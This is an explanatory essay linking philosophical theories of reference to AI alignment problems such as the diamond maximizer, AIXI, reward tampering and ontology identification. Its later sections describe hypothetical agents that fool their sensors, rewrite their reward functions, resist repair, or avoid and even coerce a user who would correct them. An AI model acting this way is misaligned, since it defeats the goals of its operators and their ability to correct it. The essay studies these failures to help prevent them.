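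If we add that the person who did the naming had a particular kind of thing in mind, we explain the word's reference by appealing to a thought that already refers. Also, a frog or a robot without language cannot borrow words from other speakers.

### A frog, a pellet and a fake diamond

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past its eyes. In a pond these are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter flicks past. Some state of the frog's visual system triggers the snap. The simplest causal theory is that an inner state is about whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's state, so on that theory it means "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because any cause that ought to count as an error instead becomes another alternative in the state's meaning.

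The distality problem is the question of which of its causes the frog's inner state is about. The fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the retina sends signals toward the brain. Each step helps cause the state, so the state could be about the fly, the light or the image.

Suppose a robot recognizes diamonds with a camera, and let $D$ be the inner state that the camera switches on. Diamonds switch on $D$, but so does cubic zirconia, a synthetic crystal that sparkles like diamond. One problem is to determine whether $D$ means "diamond" or "diamond or zirconia". Another is to determine whether $D$ is about the stone, the light from the stone or the reading in the detector. If the robot's goal is to get more of whatever $D$ means, these interpretations give it different goals. A sack of zirconia would satisfy one of them, and a lamp shining into the camera would satisfy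 another. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call the task of solving both problems together "the hard problem".

Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions. This excludes a pebble that the robot mistakes for a diamond in fog, but not zirconia, which resembles diamond even in good light, or the light itself, which also reaches the camera under normal conditions.

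### Dretske's informational theory

Fred Dretske began with the idea that some states carry information about others, as the rings in a tree stump do about the tree's age. On his definition, a state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if $C$ actually holds and, given suitable background conditions,

$$P(C\mid R)=1$$

This is a strict standard. If one in a hundred stones that switch on $D$ is zirconia, the probability of a diamond given $D$ is 0.99, and $D$ does not indicate diamonds. A state also can't indicate something mistakenly, though it can represent something mistakenly. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since things sometimes fail to perform their functions. For example, the height of the mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure. If the tube's function is to show temperature, a change in pressure makes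 it read wrongly.

A state can acquire a function through learning. Suppose a teacher trains the robot on real diamonds until $D$ comes on reliably, so that if $D$ later comes on for zirconia, it counts as an error. Jerry Fodor objected that zirconia would have switched on $D$ during the training too, if anyone had shown the robot a piece. So perhaps the robot learned to detect "diamond or zirconia" and was never shown any zirconia. The teacher did mean it to learn about diamonds, but appealing to that intention assumes that the teacher's thoughts are already about diamonds.

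Dretske illustrated the distality problem with ocean bacteria, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) recounts. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with magnetic north and so guide them down to the oxygen-poor mud they need. A person with a bar magnet can draw them upward, which kills them. The bacteria's magnets seem to be in error here if their function is to indicate oxygen-poor mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The magnets helped earlier bacteria by doing both.

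Dretske's solution was to require that the system be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. A robot with only a camera might just represent a pattern of light. But if a robot can also learn to weigh stones, scratch them and measure how well they conduct heat, and can keep adding tests, there is no fixed list of readings for $D$ to be about, and the only thing its tests have in common is the stone. Barry Loewer replied that the list becomes fixed when the learner dies. It is also unclear what makes a newly learned test a test for diamonds, and not for some slightly different class of stones.

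### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

On Fodor's own theory, what a thought means depends on how its causal links depend on one another. Suppose a jeweler sometimes mistakes zirconia for diamond. Zirconia makes her think "diamond" only because diamonds do and zirconia looks like them. If diamonds stopped causing the thought, zirconia would stop causing it too. But she could learn to spot zirconia and still recognize diamonds. The link from zirconia therefore depends on the link from diamonds but not vice versa, so on Fodor's theory her thought means "diamond".

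This seems right for the jeweler, but the robot's camera can't tell the stones apart. Any change to the camera that stops one stone from switching on $D$ also stops the other, so each stone's effect on $D$ depends on the other's. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised this difficulty using jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that people once could not distinguish. On Fodor's theory, a thought caused by both minerals could not have meant "jadeite", "nephrite", or even "jade".

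The theory also has trouble with distality. Suppose diamonds switch on $D$ through a single pattern of light. If the pattern stopped switching on $D$, diamonds would stop switching it on too. But if diamonds came to look different, the pattern would still switch it on. On this theory, the pattern's link to $D$ is therefore the basic one, and $D$ means the pattern. If many patterns can switch on $D$, none of their links is basic, and $D$ has no meaning.

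Critics also ask why these dependences should hold. Fodor can't give the obvious explanation, that zirconia reminds the jeweler of diamonds and her thought means "diamond", because the dependence is supposed to explain what her thought means.

### Teleosemantics

Teleosemantic theories derive the content of inner states from biological functions, which they usually explain by natural selection. For example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so the heart's function is to pump.

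Ruth Millikan holds that what a state means depends on what the systems that use it needed in order to succeed. The frog's prey-catching system spread because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when there was food where the frog snapped. So the state that triggers the snap means "frog food here", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. The state needn't be very reliable. A beaver's tail splash can mean danger despite many false alarms, provided the beavers that dived for cover escaped real danger often enough. Millikan's answer to the distality problem is that the frog's state refers to food rather than to light or retinal images because the food is what fed the frogs. Critics reply that frogs couldn't have caught flies without light and retinal images, so these may also be among the conditions for success.

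A well-known objection to Millikan's theory is Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called the kimu. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that red things trigger. They enjoy it, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to look at red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf here". Yet these kimu may never have seen a snorf, and they would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts that her theory gives the state this meaning.

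Karen Neander's theory avoids it. As Collier summarizes her view in *Seeing Past Causes*, a perceptual state has the content $F$ if and only if its function is to be caused by $F$. The kimu's state then means "red". The frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected them for doing so, and the frog's state means something like "small, dark, moving thing". On this reading, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no error, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand does.

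Neander also added a condition to handle distality (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The frog's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to the moving thing, and not the other way around, so the frog's inner state is about the moving thing rather than the light.

Suppose an engineer builds many versions of the diamond robot and keeps copying the ones whose stones pass a laboratory assay. On Millikan's approach, $D$ means "diamond", because the copied versions were those in which $D$ coincided with diamonds. On Neander's approach, $D$ probably means "stone that sparkles like this", because the camera responds the same way to any stone with that sparkle. The two theories agree about everything the robot does but disagree about whether it makes a mistake when it picks up zirconia. If the engineer had instead copied the robots whose stones sold best, $D$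 would probably mean something like "stone that sells" on Millikan's approach.

These theories mostly start with perception, but David Papineau starts with desires, which are closer to an agent's goals. On his theory, the object of a desire is the effect that led selection to favor it. One difficulty is that people can want sex without wanting babies, even though the desire may have spread because it produced babies. Another is that new desires have no history of selection. If someone wants for the first time to arrange ten diamonds in a spiral, Papineau has to allow that this desire gets its content from concepts that acquired their content in older desires.

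Godfrey-Smith (1998) notes in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* that it is controversial to claim that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts. On that view, if a robot formed by accident and matched the engineer's robot atom for atom, it would dig the same shafts, but its inner states would apparently be about nothing.

Philosophers disagree about how much this line of work achieved. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post, recounts a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University who thought nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's author thinks the theories made important progress.

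### Putnam's model-theoretic argument and Lewis's reply

Putnam later doubted that causal connections could settle what words refer to. His model-theoretic argument begins by changing what every word refers to without changing which sentences are true. Let $\pi$ be a rule that swaps objects around. A name that originally referred to $x$ now refers to $\pi(x)$, and a predicate that was originally true of certain objects is now true of the objects that $\pi$ puts in their place.

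Suppose, for instance, that there is a diamond in shaft A, and $\pi$ swaps it with the Moon and leaves everything else alone.

| Expression | True of this on the ordinary reading | True of this on the swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| "is the diamond" | the diamond | the Moon |
| "is in shaft A" | the diamond | the Moon |
| "is the Moon" | the Moon | the diamond |

"The diamond is in shaft A" is true on both readings, and "the Moon is in shaft A" is false on both. The same kind of reinterpretation works for every sentence in the language, so even a complete list of true sentences would not show that "diamond" refers to diamonds. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam showed that a more elaborate reinterpretation preserves the truth value of every sentence in every possible world.

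A causal theorist will reply that diamonds, not the Moon, cause people to use the word "diamond". Putnam answered that this is just another sentence, whose words, including "cause", can be reinterpreted along with the rest. David Lewis objected in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that this misunderstands the reply, which claims that causation itself connects the word to diamonds, whatever anyone's sentences about causation mean.

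Lewis argued against the bubble reading with a constraint that favors more natural properties, and he preferred to apply the same constraint to words. The perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as charge, and any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of them. By this standard, being in shaft A is fairly natural, but being whatever $\pi$ puts in the place of something in shaft A is not.

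Naturalness also helps with the disjunction problem, because defining "diamond" takes only one arrangement of atoms, while defining "diamond or zirconia" takes two. But the theory has to weigh naturalness against how people use a word, since "jade" covers two minerals. Naturalness helps much less with distality, because a voltage in a detector may be just as natural as a diamond. The theory also requires an objective fact about which properties are natural, and some philosophers doubt that there is one.

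### Referring to diamonds and finding them

A shopper who can't tell diamonds from zirconias is choosing from a tray of 30 diamonds and 70 zirconias. When she picks up a zirconia and says "this is a diamond", she is wrong, so her word refers to diamonds, just as "beech" refers to beeches even when the speaker can't recognize one. But if she picks ten stones, on average only three will be diamonds.

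Now suppose a machine tests how quickly heat flows through each stone, and that it keeps 95% of the diamonds and 5% of the zirconias. On average it keeps 28.5 diamonds and 3.5 zirconias, so about nine in ten of the stones it keeps are diamonds. It does much better than the shopper, whether or not anything inside it refers to diamonds.

This is the difference between semantic reference and reliable steering. The shopper's word has semantic reference because of its history and the community she belongs to. An agent steers reliably toward diamonds if, in the situations it is likely to meet, it adjusts its actions to where the diamonds are and so ends up with them. Steering can be more or less reliable, depending on the surroundings. A camera robot may steer very well in a mine without fakes and badly once someone scatters zirconia there, even though the history of its states has not changed.

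An inner state can easily refer to diamonds without leading the agent to them. The glass-counting robot's engineer labelled one of its variables "diamond" in ordinary English, so the label refers to diamonds, but the robot still digs the shaft that is full of glass. Reference does supply a standard for what counts as a mistake, so a shopper who wants what experts call diamonds has a reason to pay for a gemologist's certificate. But the word's reference helps her only if something leads her to act on that reason.

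### Whether language models' words refer

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, have revived discussion of these theories. A model trained only on text may be like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, which defines each word using only other Chinese words.

Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), draw on externalism to argue that the words of AI systems can refer, though they think the standard accounts are too tailored to human beings. Mandelkern and Linzen defend the standard accounts. They compare Luke with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out his sentence about Peano. The tracks don't refer to Peano, because no chain of uses connects them to him. A model trained on the text Luke read does have such a connection, though neither it nor Luke has met Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim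 to have proved that the model's words refer. They argue that this depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community in the right way, and that its lack of experience doesn't settle the question.

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), defend a more modest kind of reference. If a program copies "Shakespeare" from a text, the copy refers to Shakespeare derivatively, through its causal link to the original.

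Much of the disagreement since then has been about intentions. Kripke wrote that someone who learns a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference". Ostertag argues that without such intentions, the history of a word is not enough to fix its reference, as the case of water and oxygen shows. He accepts that models' words could refer if models have the right intentions, or if deference turns out not to be essential to reference, but he has doubts about both. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further, arguing that models cannot plausibly have the intentions that literal meaning requires. They accept externalism but point out that a speaker can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature. So Luke's ignorance doesn't show that his intentions are irrelevant.

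Others have argued that language models can refer to things. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, argues that on a Kripkean account, models can use names and kind terms with their usual reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models belong to human chains of communication and attributes the reference of their words to their designers' intentions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a language model's inner states, as well as its words, could be about anything outside the model. These states are vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarizes a later version of their answer, which has two conditions drawn from teleosemantics. The state must carry information about the world through some causal route, which can run through text, and a selection process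 must have given it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some models meet these conditions, especially those whose training includes human ratings of their answers, and that adding images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Rhee thinks this account still treats reference too much like a link between one word and one thing. He says people attribute reference to a speaker who can distinguish cases, accept corrections and keep track of a topic, for instance by not confusing Paris in France with Paris in Texas. He argues that training turns the traces of these practices in human language into stable numerical patterns, which may give models a derivative kind of reference. On his view, reference depends partly on skill in using words.

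Studies of models' inner states don't yet settle what those states refer to. Researchers have found patterns in the inner states of Llama-2 models that correspond to places and times. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that this correspondence doesn't show that a model represents those things, because different models can have similarly arranged inner states while responding to different properties of their input. This is close to the disjunction problem. If diamonds and zirconia appear in similar contexts in the training text, a vector that corresponds to diamonds may correspond almost as well to sparkling stones in general.

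Suppose a language model controls the mining robot. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the word "diamond" in the model's instructions to the digger may well refer to diamonds. But if the digger relies on the camera to decide which stones to keep, it will still bring up zirconia.

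## Why goals defined on sensations or reward miss the diamonds

A better camera would help the robot tell zirconia from diamond, but if the robot's goal is for the camera image to show diamonds, a smarter robot could still hold a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens. AI researchers have mostly studied this failure in idealized agents with unlimited computing power. Such agents never miscalculate, so if one ends up without diamonds, the problem must be in its goal or its model of the world.

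### The diamond maximizer problem

In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how to describe a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible. The program may use any finite amount of computing power, but it has to work in a world as complicated as ours, whose physical laws it may not know in advance.

He chose diamond because it has a crisp definition in terms of carbon atoms that each bond to four others. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, measured along each atom's own path through space and time. A thousand atoms at rest for two years therefore count as much as two atoms at rest for a thousand years. Even so, an early version of the page required three neighbors, which describes graphite, and a reader asked whether it should be four.

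A goal like human happiness would be much harder to define than one about diamonds. A powerful agent might also find an extreme situation that fits the definition but that nobody would call happiness. Yudkowsky expects a crisp definition of diamond to avoid both problems. Unlimited computing power removes another difficulty, because the program can examine every plan without relying on shortcuts.

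The program still faces several problems. Its computer is a physical object, so the program could damage it or rewrite itself. Other agents might predict what it will do. It also has to find the carbon atoms in whatever physics turns out to be true. Yudkowsky also describes an easier version of the problem, in which the computer stands outside the universe and nothing in the universe predicts its choices. He thought the main difficulty left in that version was connecting "carbon atom" to the agent's own model of the world, which nobody had solved. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented that he doubted making diamonds is much easier than achieving what we really care about.

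### AIXI and its reward input

If the goal concerned only the agent's inputs, the easier version would have a known solution. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealized agent that sends out acts and receives an observation and a numerical reward after each one. As *Embedded Agency* presents it, AIXI chooses its act at time $k$ by the rule

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

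The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Each $q$ is a program that might describe the agent's environment, and $U$ is a computer that can run any program. The last sum includes only programs that respond to the acts $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly the listed observations $o$ and rewards $r$. This rules out every program that conflicts with what the agent has already received.
- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a program that is $\ell(q)$ bits long. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1024 and a 12-bit program a quarter of that, so simpler environments count as more probable.
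- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final step $m$.
- The alternating sums and maxima describe planning. The agent averages over what it might receive after each act and assumes that it will choose the best act at every later step.

Suppose the robot runs AIXI, has time for one more dig, and has only two programs left that fit its past. The 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 from shaft A and 0 from shaft B. The 12-bit program predicts 0 from shaft A and 1 from shaft B. The 10-bit program has four times the weight of the 12-bit program, so the expected reward is 0.8 for shaft A and 0.2 for shaft B, and the robot digs shaft A.

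No real computer could run AIXI exactly, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if its programs are badly weighted. But even with good weights, AIXI adds up only the rewards $r$. A program $q$ might well simulate carbon atoms to predict what a mine delivers, but the atoms contribute nothing to the total. If an engineer installs a meter that sends one unit of reward for each diamond in the vault, AIXI ranks futures by what the meter sends. It rates a future with a full vault and one with a jammed meter equally if the rewards are the same.

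*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI by replacing total reward with other utility functions, and proves that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. An engineer could score the camera's pictures directly, without a meter. But these functions apply to the agent's history of actions and inputs, so unless the function accounts for how the inputs came about, a convincing film of diamonds scores as well as a vault full of real ones.

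### The delusion box

*Delusion Box*, a short reference article, credits Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau turned this idea into a general test in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They place a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program that the box uses to convert what the world sends into what the agent observes. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

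Ring and Orseau consider four agents that plan in the same way as AIXI but differ in what they maximize.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward it observes | Sets the observed reward permanently to its maximum |
| Goal seeker | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations itself |
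| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next input | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement learner faces a simple gamble. Let $p$ be its probability that it has a working delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects per step without using one. Programming the box is worth more than $p$ per step. Not programming it is worth less than $p\,\bar r+(1-p)$, even if the agent could earn the maximum reward honestly in a world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

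$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With $\bar r=0.5$, it needs a probability of two thirds. The goal seeker can need far less, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If it can fake the right observations in 2 steps but would need 10 to reach the goal, any probability above $2^{-8}$, or 1 in 256, is enough.

The knowledge seeker behaves differently because it can't learn anything more about the world beyond the box from inputs it writes itself. To rule out more environments, it has to observe the real one. It would therefore explore real mines, but it has no particular interest in diamonds and would leave them in the ground once it had learned what it could from them.

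Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. They also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because it receives the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact. An agent that has falsified its reward may therefore remain alert and resist anyone who tries to repair it.

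### Whether honest rewards could teach the right goal

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that an engineer can't train this behavior away by making sure that the robot receives reward only when there are diamonds in the vault. Even after years of this training, they argued, the robot couldn't learn from its rewards that diamonds are what counts, because the rewards would fit two hypotheses equally well.

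Suppose a display in the vault shows how many diamonds are there, and a camera reads the display and sends the number to the robot as its reward. On the distal hypothesis, the reward is the number of diamonds. On the proximal hypothesis, it is whatever number the camera sees. As long as nobody interferes with the equipment, both hypotheses predict the same rewards. (This is a version of the distality problem for theories of reference, with the difference that the robot can investigate it.)

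The robot can test which hypothesis is right by holding a card with a large number on it in front of the camera. The test will support the proximal hypothesis, because the number in front of the camera determines the reward. The engineer was in effect hoping that the robot would stay wrong about where its reward comes from. If the robot plans to maximize reward, it now has a reason to leave the card in place and stop anyone from removing it.

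In a companion essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis.
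4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses costs little, whichever of them is true.
5. If we can't conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of acts can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

The assumption that the experiment is worth the lost reward depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the robot normally receives a reward of 0.5 per step. Trying the card would raise this to 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is true, but would lose it one step's reward if the distal hypothesis is true. If the robot gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of only 0.001 and plans 10,000 steps ahead, the expected gain from trying the card is $0.001\times 0.5\times 10{,}000=5$, ten times the expected loss of about 0.5. If it plans only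 10 steps ahead, the expected gain is 0.005, which is less than the expected loss, so it should keep digging. Cohen accepts that such short-sighted agents may escape the argument, but he expects many people to want agents that plan for the long term.

Cohen discusses other exceptions. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards might strongly favor the hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess, because a hypothesis about a computer's memory cell in the physical world takes far more to specify. But an agent that does useful work in the physical world already models that world, so the memory-cell hypothesis adds little complexity. Designers could also seal an agent and its human operator in a room for the length of a task, which might rule out tampering, but Cohen doubts that many developers would accept the inconvenience without regulation.

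Some critics object that an agent trained with rewards need not be trying to get reward, just as most people don't try to maximize their dopamine. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what produces the score and then do that. This shows that a broadly capable agent must be able to pursue reward deliberately. The example is less convincing as an argument that the agent would do so everywhere, although Cohen thinks it would try the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works. Evidence about how trained systems behave bears more directly on this dispute than either argument.

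According to a popular article on The Decoder, the 2022 paper concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The paper's six assumptions support its claim about tampering more directly than they support this conclusion. For the conclusion to hold, an agent that already receives the maximum reward would also have to see some benefit in acquiring ever more power, for instance because more power makes interference with the signal slightly less likely.

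### Scoring predicted worlds

The best-known fix is to take the score out of the agent's inputs. The agent uses its world model to predict what each act would lead to, then applies its current utility function to the predicted world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with a version of this idea in 2007 and cites Daniel Dewey among those who developed it. Bill Hibbard proposed "model-based utility functions" as an answer to the delusion box. Dewey and Abram Demski write of "observation-utility" agents, which compute utility from their observations instead of receiving it as a signal. People often seem to value things this way. A woman whose dogs are asleep in another room, where she can't see or hear them, still cares how they are and judges this from what she knows about them.

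Suppose a robot has three options. It can dig shaft A, which holds ten diamonds with probability 0.3. It can stay above ground and program a delusion box to show ten diamonds. Or it can rewrite its scoring rule to always return 1,000. The robot correctly predicts the consequences of each option.

| Act | Expected diamonds | Value if the goal is future reward | Value if the present utility function scores the predicted world |
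|---|---|---|---|
| Dig shaft A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Have the box show ten diamonds | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Rewrite the scoring rule | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

A robot whose goal is future reward rewrites its scoring rule, but a robot that scores predicted worlds digs for diamonds. The second robot knows that the box would show it ten diamonds and that a rewritten rule would return 1,000. But it evaluates plans with its current rule, which counts diamonds, and neither using the box nor rewriting the rule produces any.

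In Everitt and colleagues' notation, $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ is the setting of the reward function at time $t$. An ordinary reinforcement learner at time $k$ maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ over future times, so it can gain by changing the later settings. The repaired agent maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$, which uses the setting at time $k$ to evaluate every future state.

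This protects the agent's present goal even when that goal is mistaken. Everitt and colleagues show this with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, she corrects the function. The agent can also walk around her, or step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1.

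| Type of agent | What it does | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes future reward | Makes both rocks and diamonds worth +1 | Both |
| Uses its present reward function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and plans as if it would never change | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles | Diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about what she wants | Visits her as soon as possible | Diamonds |

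The agent that plans for later changes to its reward function avoids the user, because her correction would lead its future self to remove the rocks. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to avoid her, but it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. The agent that treats her correction as evidence needs a rule for how her behavior relates to her wishes. The designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn it from data within the model. Everitt and colleagues also warn that such an agent may interrogate her by force to get information.

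Their conclusions depend on assumptions about cause and effect. One is that the agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Cohen makes two criticisms of the repair. He considers tampering with the reward function a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a world model, because an agent that already has its reward function doesn't need to model it as something its actions could change. More seriously, he argues that if the reward function takes observations as input, the agent will still arrange to receive the observations that score best. The robot in the table declined the box only because its utility function applied to diamonds in the predicted world and not to predicted pictures. Cohen thinks Everitt and colleagues' solution to this problem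 requires designers to write a perfect world model for the agent by hand, which nobody can do for the real world.

An agent that learns its own model may also get it wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a discussion of Hibbard's proposal, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Similarly, a robot that mistook the box's pictures for a view of the vault would program the box and believe it had made diamonds. Better evidence could correct that error. But even when a learned model is accurate, its variables are unlabeled, and the designer still has to define "number of diamonds" in terms of them.

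### Goals about the world, inputs, memory or acts

These designs differ in what the utility function takes as its input. If we divide the world into an agent and its environment, there are four basic possibilities: the environment's states, the agent's internal states, the agent's observations of the environment, and its acts on the environment.

| What the goal is about | Version for the mining robot | An easy way to satisfy it without diamonds |
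|---|---|---|
| The environment | There are diamonds in the vault | None |
| Observations | The camera shows diamonds | Show the camera a film |
| Internal states | The number in memory is high | Change the number |
| Acts | The arm makes digging movements | Dig in an empty field |

Researchers often use "wireheading" for both showing a robot's camera a film and changing the reward number in its memory, though the two come from different goals. A robot with a goal about its observations would build itself a virtual reality but typically have no reason to alter its memory. A robot with a goal about its memory might do either. A goal can also be about several things at once. For example, someone who wants the best results for everyone but refuses to lie has a goal about both the environment and her own acts.

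A robot's behavior often doesn't settle whether its goal is about diamonds or about its own observations. If it doesn't know that it can fool its camera, it will dig for diamonds whether it wants diamonds or pictures of them. Even if it refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality, one could still say, somewhat artificially, that it cares only about observations and intensely dislikes the observation of going in. Inspecting how the robot computes its scores gives an engineer better evidence of its goal than watching it dig.

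### An agent inside its environment

The line between agent and environment is an idealization. *Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. AIXI is in the same position. Emmy, like a real mining robot, is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

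AIXI plans as if it will keep choosing actions by the same rule until the final step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as the belief that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. A robot with that belief could predict that a tunnel will collapse on its computer and still plan as if it would choose its next action normally.

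Choosing also becomes harder to define when the agent's choice is a fact about the world it is modeling. If a robot knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will dig shaft A, the probability of finding diamonds given that it digs shaft B is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. An agent that reasons by logical proof can even pick the worse option. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants the larger sum. If it will take the $5, then the sentence "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, because in standard logic a conditional with a false first part is always true. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that searches for proofs about the outcome of each choice, and shows that, given enough time, it proves this sentence and therefore takes the $5.

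One way to make AIXI part of its world is to have it predict its own acts and inputs as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for some sequences of acts, the agent never reliably learns the pattern even in a trivial world that returns each act as the next input. Their proof assumes that an adversary picks the acts, and they don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause this failure. A standard adjustment to the probabilities lets the agent learn any deterministic world. They prefer a version called reflective AIXI, which can reason about agents as powerful as itself but still needs unlimited computing power.

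When an agent is part of its environment, the designer has to specify which part of the environment its goal is about. The robot's camera and memory are physical objects in the same world as the vault, and a high number in memory is an arrangement of matter, just as a diamond is. A goal about the environment could therefore be about the number or the diamond.

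## Locating diamonds in a world model that changes

Suppose the engineer decides that her robot should score predicted worlds by the diamonds in them, regardless of what its camera and memory contain. She then has to write a test that finds diamonds in the robot's model of the world and keeps working as the robot revises that model. Yudkowsky called this the ontology identification problem. An ontology is the set of basic things and properties that a model uses to describe the world.

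His article *Ontology identification problem*, from Arbital, an online collection of technical explanations, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. The engineer may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since carbon nuclei contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks might contain something else. Or she may know exactly what diamonds are but not how the robot's model represents them.

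### A test written for atoms

Suppose the engineer knows about atoms but not about nuclei. Her robot models the world as a list of atoms. Each entry gives the atom's type as a number, with 6 for carbon, and lists the other atoms it bonds to. Her test counts the entries of type 6 that bond to exactly four other entries of type 6. It gives the right answer for any future that the robot considers.

Then the robot learns nuclear and quantum physics and replaces its list of atoms with a model of quantum fields. The new model predicts everything the old one did and more. It still represents the diamonds in the vault, as patterns in the fields, but it has no entries of type 6. The test now returns 0 for every future, so every act has an expected utility of 0 and the robot has no reason to dig.

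The test could also pick out the wrong thing. Suppose the robot keeps its old list of atoms as a quick program for planning chemistry, and its new model describes the computer that runs this program, including the computer's memory. Then the only items of type 6 left in the robot's model are in that memory. If the robot counted them, it would leave the mine alone and fill the computer with simulated diamonds.

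Yudkowsky imagines a version of AIXI that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. This agent can't accept quantum physics, however strong the evidence. Its simplest remaining explanation of quantum experiments is that it lives in a universe of atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to its camera. Its utility function counts carbon atoms in the universe outside the simulation, so it tries to make diamonds there. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what the agent would actually do.

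An agent that can believe in quantum physics has the same problem if its utility function gives every quantum universe the same score. Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.999999 to a quantum universe and one in a million to the universe with the giant computer. Digging shaft A would bring up three real diamonds on average, but they score 0. Another act would create a thousand diamonds in the outer universe if that universe exists, so it scores $0.000001\times 1000=0.001$. The robot chooses the second act, even though it is almost certain that the act will achieve nothing.

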